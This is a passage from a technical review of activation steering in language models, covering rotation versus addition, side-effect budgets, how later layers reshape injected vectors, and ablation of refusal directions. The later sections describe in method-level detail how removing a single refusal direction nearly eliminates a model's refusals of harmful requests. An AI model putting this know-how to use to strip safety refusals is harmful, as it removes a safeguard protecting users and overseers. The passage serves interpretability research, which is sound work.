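where γ is its cosine similarity with s. Some methods choose γ directly and others turn every activation by the same angle. With a fixed angle, a layer sweep measures the response to a turn of that size. With a fixed γ, the size of the turn depends on where the activation starts. To reach γ = 0.5, an activation perpendicular to s has to turn by 30°, while one that already has a cosine of 0.3 has to turn by only about 12.5°. The sweep then measures behaviour at equal final alignment, and layers that start out closer to the vector get smaller changes.

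Rotating an activation doesn't change its length. For small pushes, rotation and the fixed-share rule are almost the same, since a perpendicular push of 10% of the activation's length turns it by 5.7° and lengthens it by only 0.5%. At a relative strength of 100%, they differ a lot, because the push turns the activation by 45° and makes it 41% longer.

### What the angle does and what the length does

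Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and length, and a single coefficient controls both. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthful answers, positive sentiment and non-toxic text, always at the layer three quarters of the way through each model.

To find where the information about these properties is, they first trained linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The pattern was the same in every model, and the classifiers trained on length alone never got above 58%, where guessing gets about 50%. So the direction carries almost everything that a linear classifier can use, at least for these properties.

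This might suggest that steering should always preserve length, but the next experiment did not support that. For each token, Aparin and Gaintseva computed the coefficient that brings the activation to a chosen γ by addition:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Here c is the activation's cosine with s before steering. For c = 0 and γ = 0.7, α is 0.98r and the activation becomes 40% longer. Rotating to the same γ gives the same direction but keeps the original length, so any difference between the two methods must come from the length. At high γ, the rotated activations did much more damage to the model's general abilities.

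They then set the length directly by multiplying the rotated activation by a factor β. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and the table gives it as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the steered behaviour.

| Target γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1 | Behaviour, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
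| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise the last row, where 20% more length improves perplexity by a factor of 1.8, from 152 to 84 times the normal level. But the model is equally useless at both levels. At γ = 0.3, where the model still predicts text tolerably well, the extra length makes practically no difference, and the behaviour changes more than it does at 0.7. For usable steering strengths, the results mainly show that it is important to get the angle right.

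They suggest that when the steering direction takes up a large part of an activation, a longer activation has more room for other information. Normalisation is another possible explanation. If an activation is 20% longer but points the same way, the next layer gets the same input after normalisation and writes the same output, which is now a sixth smaller relative to the stream. The later layers, whose input is distorted, therefore change the stream less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

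Rotation also assumes that preserving length is natural. This is most convincing if the activations at a layer all have about the same length, and so lie near the surface of a sphere. That is roughly true in the Llama and Qwen models, where the standard deviation of the length at the last token of the prompt is between 4% and 15% of the mean, depending on the model and the kind of text. In Gemma 2 9B it is between 17% and 88%, averaging 53%. Aparin and Gaintseva think this is because Gemma's architecture applies an extra normalisation after each part of a layer. On the tokens Gemma generates, the spread is smaller, at 21%, but still larger than in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

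The spread matters when the added vector has a constant length. Suppose the vector has a relative strength of 10% for an activation of average length. With a spread of 53%, its relative strength is 21% for an activation one standard deviation shorter than average and 6.5% for one that is one standard deviation longer. With the 8% spread of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures are 10.9% and 9.3%. One average length per layer is good enough for Llama, but for Gemma it is safer to scale the vector separately for each token.

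### Comparing vectors at the same side effect

Two pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. If a moved vector happens to lie in a sensitive direction, it may change behaviour more than the layer's own vector and also do more damage elsewhere. To rule this out, Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at a fixed side-effect budget. They measure the side effect as

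K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

The sum runs over a set N of neutral sentences x, for which they use 200 sentences from Wikipedia. The unsteered model gives the probabilities p₀ for the next token after x, and the steered model gives p_T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

with a sum over all possible next tokens w. It is 0 if steering changes nothing and grows as the predictions move apart. Their budgets lie between 0.0012 and 0.0028, which is small. A shift from 50–50 to about 53–47 in a choice between two tokens gives a divergence of 0.002.

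A researcher can set the strength a directly, but not K. Sadeghi and Becker therefore steer at six strengths, record K and the change in behaviour at each, and interpolate. They interpolate in √K because it grows roughly in proportion to a for small pushes. Suppose one strength gives K = 0.0009 and an effect of 0.30, the next gives K = 0.0036 and an effect of 0.60, and the budget for K is 0.0020. The square roots of these K values are 0.030, 0.060 and about 0.045, so the budget is about halfway between the two measurements in √K, and the estimated effect at the budget is about 0.45.

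In the same experiments, Sadeghi and Becker compared difference-in-means vectors with directions chosen to detect a property as accurately as possible. They could steer 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly along the detecting directions within the budget. Since K grows with the square of the strength, the difference-in-means vectors cause roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times the disturbance at equal length. But the difference-in-means vectors still steered truthfulness better. At the same side effect, the detecting direction had only 21% of their effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

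Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee equal disturbance either. In Gemma 3 12B, a relative strength of 10% had about 100 times the side effect that it had in the other two models, and Sadeghi and Becker had to reduce it to 1% to bring the side effect into the same range. They attribute this to Gemma's very long activations, but length alone can't be the reason, because their rule already scales the push to it. Perhaps a few coordinates account for most of the length. For example, an activation with one entry of 100 and 99 entries of size 1 has a length of about 100.5. A 10% push then has a length of about 10, the same as the 99 smaller entries taken together, which makes it a huge push if most of what the model uses is in those entries.

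Relative strength is still a decent rough guide. Raj measured how much worse steered models became at predicting text and found that this decline had a rank correlation of 0.82 with η over 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering.

A fixed budget also changes what a layer sweep measures. A sweep at equal relative strength shows which layers respond most to a push of a given size, while a sweep at equal K shows which layers give the most change in behaviour for a given amount of disturbance. A late layer that barely responds will get a very strong push before it reaches the budget. This can be reasonable, but researchers have to report the relative strength along with the effect, or the layer will look much more responsive than it is.

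No budget accounts for every effect of steering. Sadeghi and Becker measure K on one predicted token after neutral text, and they note that two interventions with equal K can disrupt the task itself by different amounts. They ran into this problem when they tested a form of rotation that turns activations by an amount that depends on their current direction. For some directions in Llama and Qwen, it acted two to ten times as strongly on the task texts as on the neutral sentences, so those directions got a larger push on the task than the budget implied.

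Raj uses another kind of budget, a limit on how many percentage points of accuracy the model may lose on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. With a limit of 3 points, the chosen settings still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear, because Raj used just 64 problems.

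### A procedure for a fair transfer sweep

A fair transfer sweep can combine the fixed-share rule with a side-effect budget. The fixed-share rule keeps the tested strengths sensible at every layer, and the budget corrects for differences between layers that remain at equal relative strength.

1. Compute the source vector at layer s, and compute each tested layer's own vector from the same examples. Scale all of them to length 1. If testing every layer costs too much, seven or so depths are enough to show the overall shape.

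2. Measure the length of the activations at each tested layer, using the tokens that will receive the vector and leaving out the first token of the prompt. If the lengths vary widely, as in Gemma, scale the push for each token separately. Otherwise one average per layer will do.

3. At each layer t, add the source vector at several relative strengths, for example 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Use the same token positions at every layer. Do the same with layer t's own vector and with a number of random directions.

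4. For every run, record the change in behaviour on the test questions and the side effect K on a fixed set of neutral sentences.

5. Choose one budget for all layers and read off each vector's effect at that budget by interpolating in √K. If a vector doesn't reach the budget, test stronger pushes or leave the cell empty. Repeat the reading at a quarter of the budget and at four times the budget, which needs no new runs if the tested strengths cover that range. A result that depends on the exact budget is not worth much.

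6. To name a best layer, choose it on one set of questions and measure its effect on another, so that lucky noise doesn't decide the winner.

7. Report E(s, t) and E(t, t) side by side for every layer, with the relative strength that each vector needed to reach the budget. Compute the ratio E(s, t)/E(t, t) only at layers where the layer's own vector clearly beats the random directions.

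## What later layers do to an injected vector

A vector added at layer 9 reaches layer 20 along with the changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between. To measure the combined effect, a researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the vector, then subtracts the layer 20 residual stream of the run without it from that of the run with it. This difference, the induced shift, can point in a very different direction from the added vector.

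### The added vector and the response

Let x(t) be the stream entering layer t, and Fₖ(x) everything that layer k adds to it, attention and MLP together. Suppose a researcher adds αv to the stream entering layer s. The induced shift at a later layer t is then

Δ(t) = αv + Σ [Fₖ(steered stream) − Fₖ(original stream)]

where the sum runs over the layers from s to t − 1. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses essentially this split for the stream after the last layer. The term αv arrives unchanged because of the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past each layer. The sum is the later layers' response, which can reinforce the vector, cancel it or point somewhere else entirely.

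The split is exact, but it only describes a run that has already happened. To predict the shift, one can approximate each layer by its derivative. Let Jₖ be the matrix that gives the change in layer k's output for a small change in its input. A small shift δ entering the layer leaves it as δ + Jₖδ, or (I + Jₖ)δ, where I is the identity matrix. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes this matrix for every layer of several models. Applying it layer after layer gives the first-order formula:

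Δ(t) ≈ (I + Jₜ₋₁) ⋯ (I + Jₛ₊₁)(I + Jₛ) αv

For two layers and α = 1, this multiplies out to v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v. The terms are the original vector, each layer's response to it, and layer 2's response to layer 1's response. Over 20 layers, the product has about a million terms, only one of which is the original vector.

In a toy example, the stream is two numbers wide and passes through three identical layers. Each layer adds −0.2 times the first number to the first number and 0.5 times the first number to the second. The vector (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.5) after one layer, (0.64, 0.9) after two and (0.51, 1.22) after three. After the third layer, the cosine between the shift and the original vector is 0.39, even though the skip connections carried the vector forward unchanged.

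Real layers do some of this cancelling. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the cosine between a layer's output and the next layer's averages about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first wrote, on average. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set.

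One proposed explanation for why steering often needs such large coefficients is that layers cancel what the previous layer wrote. This is plausible, but the previous layer didn't write the steering vector, and whether the next layer cancels it depends on which directions the vector contains.

### When the first-order formula fails

The formula is accurate only for small vectors. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the vector's length. Doubling α therefore doubles the predicted shift but roughly quadruples the error.

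For very large vectors, even the formula's predicted direction is wrong. The formula predicts a shift that grows in proportion to α and keeps the same direction. However, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that the total output of layers that read normalised copies stays below a fixed limit however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit, so it eventually dominates and the induced shift turns back towards v.

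The derivatives also depend on the activation, so the same vector can cause different shifts at different tokens. The differences may be smaller than this suggests. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that a layer's derivatives at different activations are strongly correlated, provided the model can reach those activations. However, they change only the last token's activation. When a researcher adds the vector at every token, attention also brings in the shifts from earlier tokens, so the formula has to treat all the tokens' activations as one long vector. The derivatives in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* come from single tokens without context, so they leave out this effect.

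This linearity doesn't follow from the fact that layers add to the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but an injection changes all the later outputs in non-linear ways. Researchers have observed that an added vector often carries through well, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### Removing the vector again

Because the split is exact, an experiment could add the vector at an early layer and subtract it at a later one, leaving only the response of the layers in between. If those layers have already turned the vector into something that persists without it, the effect on behaviour should survive the subtraction.

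In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. In all 14 cases they carried forward, subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless it was done late in the network. The first layers at which much of the effect survived were 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Other vectors of matched size had already begun to affect the answer before those layers, so even the surviving effect may not come from a representation of the task.

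These vectors seem to work by staying in the residual stream, where many later layers can read them. Their direct effect on the output isn't enough to steer the model. In a supplementary run, adding the vector only after the last layer did almost nothing, though Shih and colleagues consider that set of tests inconclusive because a numerical check failed.

There are two reasons to be careful with the subtraction result. First, if the layers in between have already cancelled 30% of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves −30%, which may itself do harm. Second, in the two settings where Shih and colleagues measured the vectors' length, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with correct and with shuffled demonstrations. When the vectors were only as long as that difference, they had almost no effect.

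### One trained vector per layer

The most detailed measurements of induced shifts come from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, for each model, trained a single vector at the output of one layer, starting from zero. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which the model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the vector to make correct solutions more likely. They repeated this for every layer and tested each vector on six mathematics benchmarks.

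Unsteered Qwen scored 14.3% on average, and full fine-tuning raised this to 43.8%. Adding a single vector gave 35.1% at layer 0 and 40.1% at layer 16, the best layer. Nearly all the other layers fell between these scores, but the last layer reached only 29.4%, and layers 23 and 24 only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the poor results at layers 23 and 24 to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25. A vector trained just after that step did as well as layer 25's own vector, so whether a vector works can depend on whether it is added before or after a single normalisation step.

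In Llama, the unsteered model scored 11.7%, fine-tuning gave 26.4%, and steering at any single layer except the last gave between 20.1% and 24.7%. These figures overstate the benefit of the Llama vectors, because the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities. When it always picked the most probable token, it scored 21.5% without steering and between 21.3% and 26.6% with single vectors. Much of the gain in Llama may therefore come from making token choice less random, which many unrelated directions could do. The gain in Qwen is more robust, because when Qwen always picked the most probable token, it scored 24.8% without steering and mostly 36% to 44% with it.

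### How the shifts change on the way

One possible reason so many layers do about equally well is that an early vector turns into the later layers' own vectors as it moves through the model. To test this, Sinii and colleagues computed the shift it induces at every later layer and summarised that shift with two cosines.

**Agreement across tokens** is the average cosine between each token's shift and the mean shift over the whole dataset. It is 1 if the vector shifts every token in the same direction.

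**Match with the layer's own vector** is the average cosine similarity between each token's shift and the vector trained at the later layer. It is 1 if the early vector shifts every token in the same direction as the later layer's vector.

In Qwen, agreement across tokens was always at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It then declined with distance, to a low of 0.29 in the table, and rose again at the end. In Llama, agreement for the shift from layer 0 was lowest in the middle of the network, falling to 0.24 at layer 11, and had recovered to 0.46 by layer 19.

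The match with the later layers' own vectors fell much faster. The table follows Qwen's layer-0 vector through the network.

| Layer | Agreement across tokens | Match with the layer's own vector | Match of the mean shift (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 26 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
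| 27 (last) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the match by the agreement. A token's shift can match the layer's own vector poorly because the shifts scatter around their mean, or because the mean points in a different direction from that vector. If the shifts are about equally long, the division removes the effect of the scatter. At the last layer it gives 0.12/0.57 = 0.21, which agrees with the cosine that Sinii and colleagues measured directly between mean shifts.

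Even with this correction, the layer-0 vector's mean shift is 79 degrees away from layer 14's own vector, so it clearly has not turned into that vector. But "nearly perpendicular" is a poor description of neighbouring layers. The shift from layer 13, one layer on, has a cosine of 0.55 with layer 14's own vector, or 0.64 after the correction. That may be close to the best one can expect, since two vectors trained separately at the same layer would probably not match perfectly either.

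The pattern changes again at the output, where Sinii and colleagues compared the mean final shifts from all of Qwen's injection layers. Every pair that excluded the last layer had a cosine of at least 0.75, and these shifts formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and another for layers 18 to 26. The last layer's vector had a cosine of about 0.21 to the rest.

The final layer alone appears to turn nearly perpendicular shifts into similar ones. Just before it, the mean shift from layer 0 has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the vector trained at layer 26, but just after it, the cosine between the two shifts is 0.75 or more.

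The cosine of 0.75 may not mean that the vectors all produce the same useful change in the output, because a few very large coordinates could again be inflating it. Passing a random vector of the same length through the network would help test this. If its final shift was just as similar to the others, the 0.75 would have little to do with mathematics.

### The last layer pushes an opening word

No later layer processes a vector added at the last layer, so it acts directly on the next-token scores. Sinii and colleagues multiplied Qwen's last-layer vector by the output matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises most. The top token was "To", and on 1,000 problems the vector raised the probability of "To" most at the very start of the answer.

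Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector applied, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the last-layer vector's gain. Most of that vector's benefit in Qwen therefore comes from making the model start its answer with "To", presumably because the word tends to introduce a worked solution ("To find the area, ...").

The vector for Llama's last layer was weaker and favoured "Step" and "final". Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and it helped more than the vector did when the model always picked the most probable token. This makes sense because a last-layer vector applies the same push at every token, including later ones, where "Step" is usually wrong.

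A single layer's response can add substantially to a vector's effect. Qwen's layer-26 vector, added just before the final layer, reached 36.9%, compared with 29.4% for the last layer's own vector. When Sinii and colleagues added the layer-26 vector after the final layer instead, which kept the skip part but removed the layer's response, its effect fell to about that of the last layer's vector. Adding it between the final layer's attention and MLP preserved over half of the gain, so the MLP's response accounts for much of the difference.

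This is also a small transfer experiment. The layer-26 vector worked about as well at layer 27 as layer 27's own vector, and the same was true of the corresponding move in Llama. The layer-26 vector did lose the extra effect it had at its source layer.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a similar weakness near the output in vectors trained differently, to make a frozen model imitate a copy improved by reinforcement learning. Fixed vectors worked well at low and middle layers but poorly near the end. Letting the strength vary from token to token improved the results at all four late layers they tested, while adding the same number of parameters without that flexibility didn't. They attribute this to a late vector having too few layers after it to turn a fixed addition into changes that suit the context. This could also contribute to the drop near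 layer 17 in Llama 2, although those vectors were not trained.

### Forcing vectors to be perpendicular

Perpendicular vectors can still cause the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors at each of layers 14 and 15 in Qwen, each constrained to be perpendicular to those before it. None of the new vectors matched the original at its layer, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. They take this as evidence that the layers don't have many interchangeable directions, and that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

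Cai and colleagues got a milder result from the same kind of test. They trained eight successive sets of vectors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each set perpendicular to the earlier ones at every steered layer. On science questions, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%. The decline was sharper in smaller models. Their training may have been better at finding the remaining directions because they steered several layers at once and trained by imitation, which gives feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer.

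The test with perpendicular vectors also leaves one result in Qwen unexplained. At layer 14, the layer-0 vector produces a shift nearly perpendicular to that layer's own vector, yet it brings accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 40.0% for layer 14's own vector. Unlike the trained perpendicular vectors, this shift varies from token to token, which may be why it works.

### One direction or several mechanisms

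Panickssery and colleagues interpret their transfer sweep as evidence that one general direction works at many depths. Sinii and colleagues favour the explanation that vectors at different layers produce similar results through different mechanisms. This explanation is clearly right for the last layer, because the vector there makes an opening word more likely, which is not the main effect of the other vectors.

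In the rest of the network, the evidence suggests that vectors trained at distant layers differ, but later layers turn most of them into similar changes at the output. Vectors trained at nearby layers may well have similar directions. Two vectors can have the same effect when added at their own layers but fail when a researcher swaps them, because each depends on the layers after its injection point.

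Sinii and colleagues don't test this directly, because they always add each vector where they trained it, except in the move across the final layer. One could add the layer-14 vector at layer 20 and compare its effect with that of layer 20's own vector. One could also take the mean shift that the layer-0 vector causes at layer 14 and add it there as a fixed vector. This would test whether the part of the shift common to all tokens is enough or the variation between tokens also matters.

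These results come from trained vectors and may not carry over to difference-in-means vectors. Training adjusts a vector through all the later layers at once, so the vector can use their responses in any way that increases reward, and the vectors trained at layers 14 and 20 need not be related. Difference-in-means vectors at those layers are related, because the difference between two sets of texts at layer 20 is partly the model's own response to their difference at layer 14. In the earlier refusal example, adding u at layer 8 makes layer 12 write w, which is what the vector from layer 20 contains. The induced shift should therefore match the later layer's own vector better than it does for trained vectors, unless attention has brought in much new information from other tokens or the injected vector is too large. Checking this would require no training, only running the model with and without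 the vector.

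## Removing one direction at every layer

Arditi and colleagues take a refusal direction from one layer and ablate it at every layer. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, they take the direction from layer 12 and remove it at all 32 layers. They wanted to show that refusal depends on a single direction, and the procedure also tests whether a direction transfers to other layers. Removing the layer 12 direction everywhere should stop the model from refusing if the direction is valid at every depth, but it could also do so if the direction is valid at only a few layers.

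### Choosing one direction from many

The experiment covers 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested each model's candidate vectors, one per layer and token position after the instruction, on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they hadn't used to compute them. To avoid generating full replies, they measured only how likely the reply was to open like a refusal. If P is the total probability of the tokens that typically begin a model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", the measure is

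ln(P / (1 − P))

It is 0 when P is one half and −5 when P is about 0.7%.

Adding a candidate had to raise the average of this measure above 0 on the harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the next-token probabilities on those instructions nearly unchanged (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1). The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might just block the words that open a refusal. Of the candidates that passed, Arditi and colleagues chose the one whose ablation gave the lowest average on the harmful instructions. The search varied the source layer, but the ablation always covered all layers.

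The last two columns of the table give the averages for the chosen directions.

| Model | Source layer | Layers in model | Share of depth | Harmful, after ablation | Harmless, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 0.63 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 0.53 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 0.58 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 0.78 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 0.63 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
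| Yi 34B | 37 | 60 | 0.62 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 0.56 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 0.50 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 32 | 0.44 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 | 40 | 0.65 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 | 80 | 0.26 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 32 | 0.38 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 | 80 | 0.31 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

The source layers vary much more than the best layers in the matched sweeps. In Llama 2 13B, the direction comes from layer 26, while the strongest layers for steering with lettered answers were usually 14 and 15. Many layers may supply nearly equally good directions, so that small differences determine which layer is selected. That would be consistent with one direction being shared across depths. The models may instead really differ, and the selected layers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

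For the main test, Arditi and colleagues generated full replies to 100 new harmful instructions. Ablation reduced refusals across the models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, such as one that explains why the Earth isn't flat. The side effects were small. The model's average prediction loss on web text rose from 2.348 to 2.362.

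### Why addition stays at the source layer

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, but Arditi and colleagues added it only at its source layer. This experiment therefore doesn't test the vector at other layers, so the evidence that it is valid at all depths has to come from the removal experiment.

Ablation is easier to apply at every layer than addition because it needs no steering coefficient. Each activation determines how much to remove, so if the component along the direction is three times as large at a late layer, ablation removes three times as much. For addition, Arditi and colleagues use a coefficient of 1, which moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one at the source layer. At another layer, the two averages are a different distance apart, so the same vector would fall short or overshoot.

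A coefficient of 1 does not always work well, even at the source layer. In Llama 3 70B, adding the direction with this coefficient raises the refusal measure on harmless instructions only to 0.1, or about even odds of a refusal, although ablating the same direction works well. This could mean that the direction is necessary for refusal but not sufficient, or just that the vector is too short.

Repeating ablation across layers also has a different effect from repeating addition. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the direction. Ablation reduces it to 0, and if the next layer writes 3 along the direction, the next ablation removes only that 3. Adding 5 at each of three layers adds 15 in total, even if the layers themselves write nothing along the direction. Over 32 layers, the same coefficient would add 160, which is 16 times the original component.

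Removing a direction once may not be enough, because later layers can add it back. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a layer-40 direction at all 80 layers of a Llama model. The direction corresponds to one of the ways the model responds when a prompt puts pressure on its trained values. On two sets of 50 prompts, removal reduced such responses from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5, while removing a random direction had no effect. The reduction is clear, but a good part of the behaviour remained.

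Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also remove a direction at every layer and add a vector at only one. In Llama 3 8B, the vector they add comes from layer 16, while the direction they remove comes from layer 12 and a different token position. Evidently, a good direction to remove is not always the best one to add.

Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector at its source layer alone. In Llama 3 8B, this worked as well as ablation at every layer, with 1% refusals and 16% safe replies. Skip connections carry the subtraction forward to all later layers, but the layers before the source run as usual, which suggests that stopping refusals doesn't require removing the direction there. Subtraction raised the model's prediction loss on its own harmless replies from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213, because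 subtraction also shifts activations that had little of the direction.

### What a successful removal leaves open

Suppose the removed direction is (1, 0) and the direction a late layer would supply is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. Ablation removes the 0.8 and leaves (0, 0.6). In general, if the cosine is c, ablation leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of the late layer's direction. This fraction is still 0.31 when the cosine is 0.95, and rises to 0.87 when the cosine is 0.5.

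The cosine of 0.8 is only an illustration, but all layers are unlikely to have exactly the same direction, since Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors became less similar as the distance between layers grew. In this example, the averages for harmful and harmless instructions would still be 0.6 times as far apart at the late layer as before ablation. If the model stops refusing anyway, the remaining difference may be too small to trigger a refusal, or later layers may not use it. Or the difference may never reach the late layer, because the ablation has already disrupted the computation that produces it.

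This could happen in the earlier hypothetical, where layer 12 reads the harm direction u and writes the refusal direction w. Removing u at every layer prevents layer 12 from detecting harm, so it doesn't write w. If w is removed at every layer instead, layer 12 still writes it, but the next ablation deletes it. Both removals stop the refusal, although u has no effect after layer 12 and w is absent before it. So removing a direction at every layer can work perfectly even when the direction matters at only one stage.

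Real models may have such stages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which models recognise harmful requests in some layers and refuse them in others. Arditi and colleagues also say that their direction could represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

Removing the direction at every layer also can't show which layers mattered. A more informative experiment would remove it in a small block of layers, such as four, and move the block through the network. The results would still need careful interpretation, since later layers might write the direction again after it is removed in an early block.

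The way the direction was chosen also limits the conclusion. Llama 3 8B has 26 layers in the allowed range and five token positions, which gives 130 candidate directions before applying the other two conditions. Arditi and colleagues selected one for its effect when removed at every layer, then tested it on new instructions, so its success isn't just luck on the validation set. The result shows that at least one direction works this way, but a direction from a typical layer might do much worse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reduces the number of candidates by averaging activations over the tokens at the end of the prompt, or over the model's whole written reasoning, but it still computes a direction at each of a range of layers.

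Finally, removing a direction may not stop all refusals, even if the direction is valid at every layer. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 kinds of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the direction for unsafe requests at all layers nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, or that treated the model as a person. This is not surprising, because by the formula above, removing one direction leaves 80% to 92% of the length of another at those cosines. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly.

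This makes a partial result like Jalal-Kamali's harder to interpret. The responses could survive because the direction changes with depth, or equally because some prompts rely on another direction at the same depth.

### A direction for every layer

The obvious alternative is to compute a separate direction at each layer and remove it only there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and therefore 62 refusal directions. With r̂ₗ for the direction at layer l, scaled to length 1, the operation is

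x − wₗ r̂ₗr̂ₗᵀx

The weight wₗ determines how much of the component to remove, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary ablation. The 62 layers form 14 consecutive regions, each with its own weight. In four other models, the paper again uses one direction per layer but gives all layers of a model the same weight.

This avoids the mismatch in the example above, because each layer loses the component along its own direction. But it no longer tests whether one direction works at every depth. It also brings back a coefficient, and partial removals compound across layers. If all 32 layers used the same direction with a weight of 0.1, and no layer wrote the component back, only 0.9³², or about 3%, of the original component would remain at the end.

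Ablating directions at early layers changes the harmful and harmless activations at later ones, such as layer 40, so their difference in means may no longer match the direction computed in the unmodified model. The researcher could instead compute the directions layer by layer, from first to last, with the ablations at earlier layers already active.

The paper's use of separate directions in Gemma is not evidence that a single direction would have failed. The paper uses ablation to study whether a model can report that a researcher has injected a vector into it, rather than transfer between layers. Removing the refusal directions raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-report rate from 0% to 7.3%. Testing transfer would require comparing a single direction at all layers with separate directions, with the same limit on side effects. If the two worked equally well, separate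 directions would be unnecessary, even if the cosine similarities between the layers' directions were low.

### Different effects at layers 9, 20 and 31

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) give more direct evidence that layers differ. In Gemma 2 9B, they distinguish refusals of harmful requests from refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". At layer 20, they trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate self-reference questions from ordinary ones. The two classifiers' directions have a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. The difference-in-means direction for harmful requests has a cosine of 0.68 with the first classifier's direction and 0.24 with the second's.

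For the ablations they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off 250 features associated with harmful requests, or 250 associated with self-reference, at one layer at a time. A language model then rated how fully each reply complied with the request, from 0 to 5. The table shows the change in this rating.

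| Layer | Harmful-request features off, harmful requests | Self-reference features off, self-reference questions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

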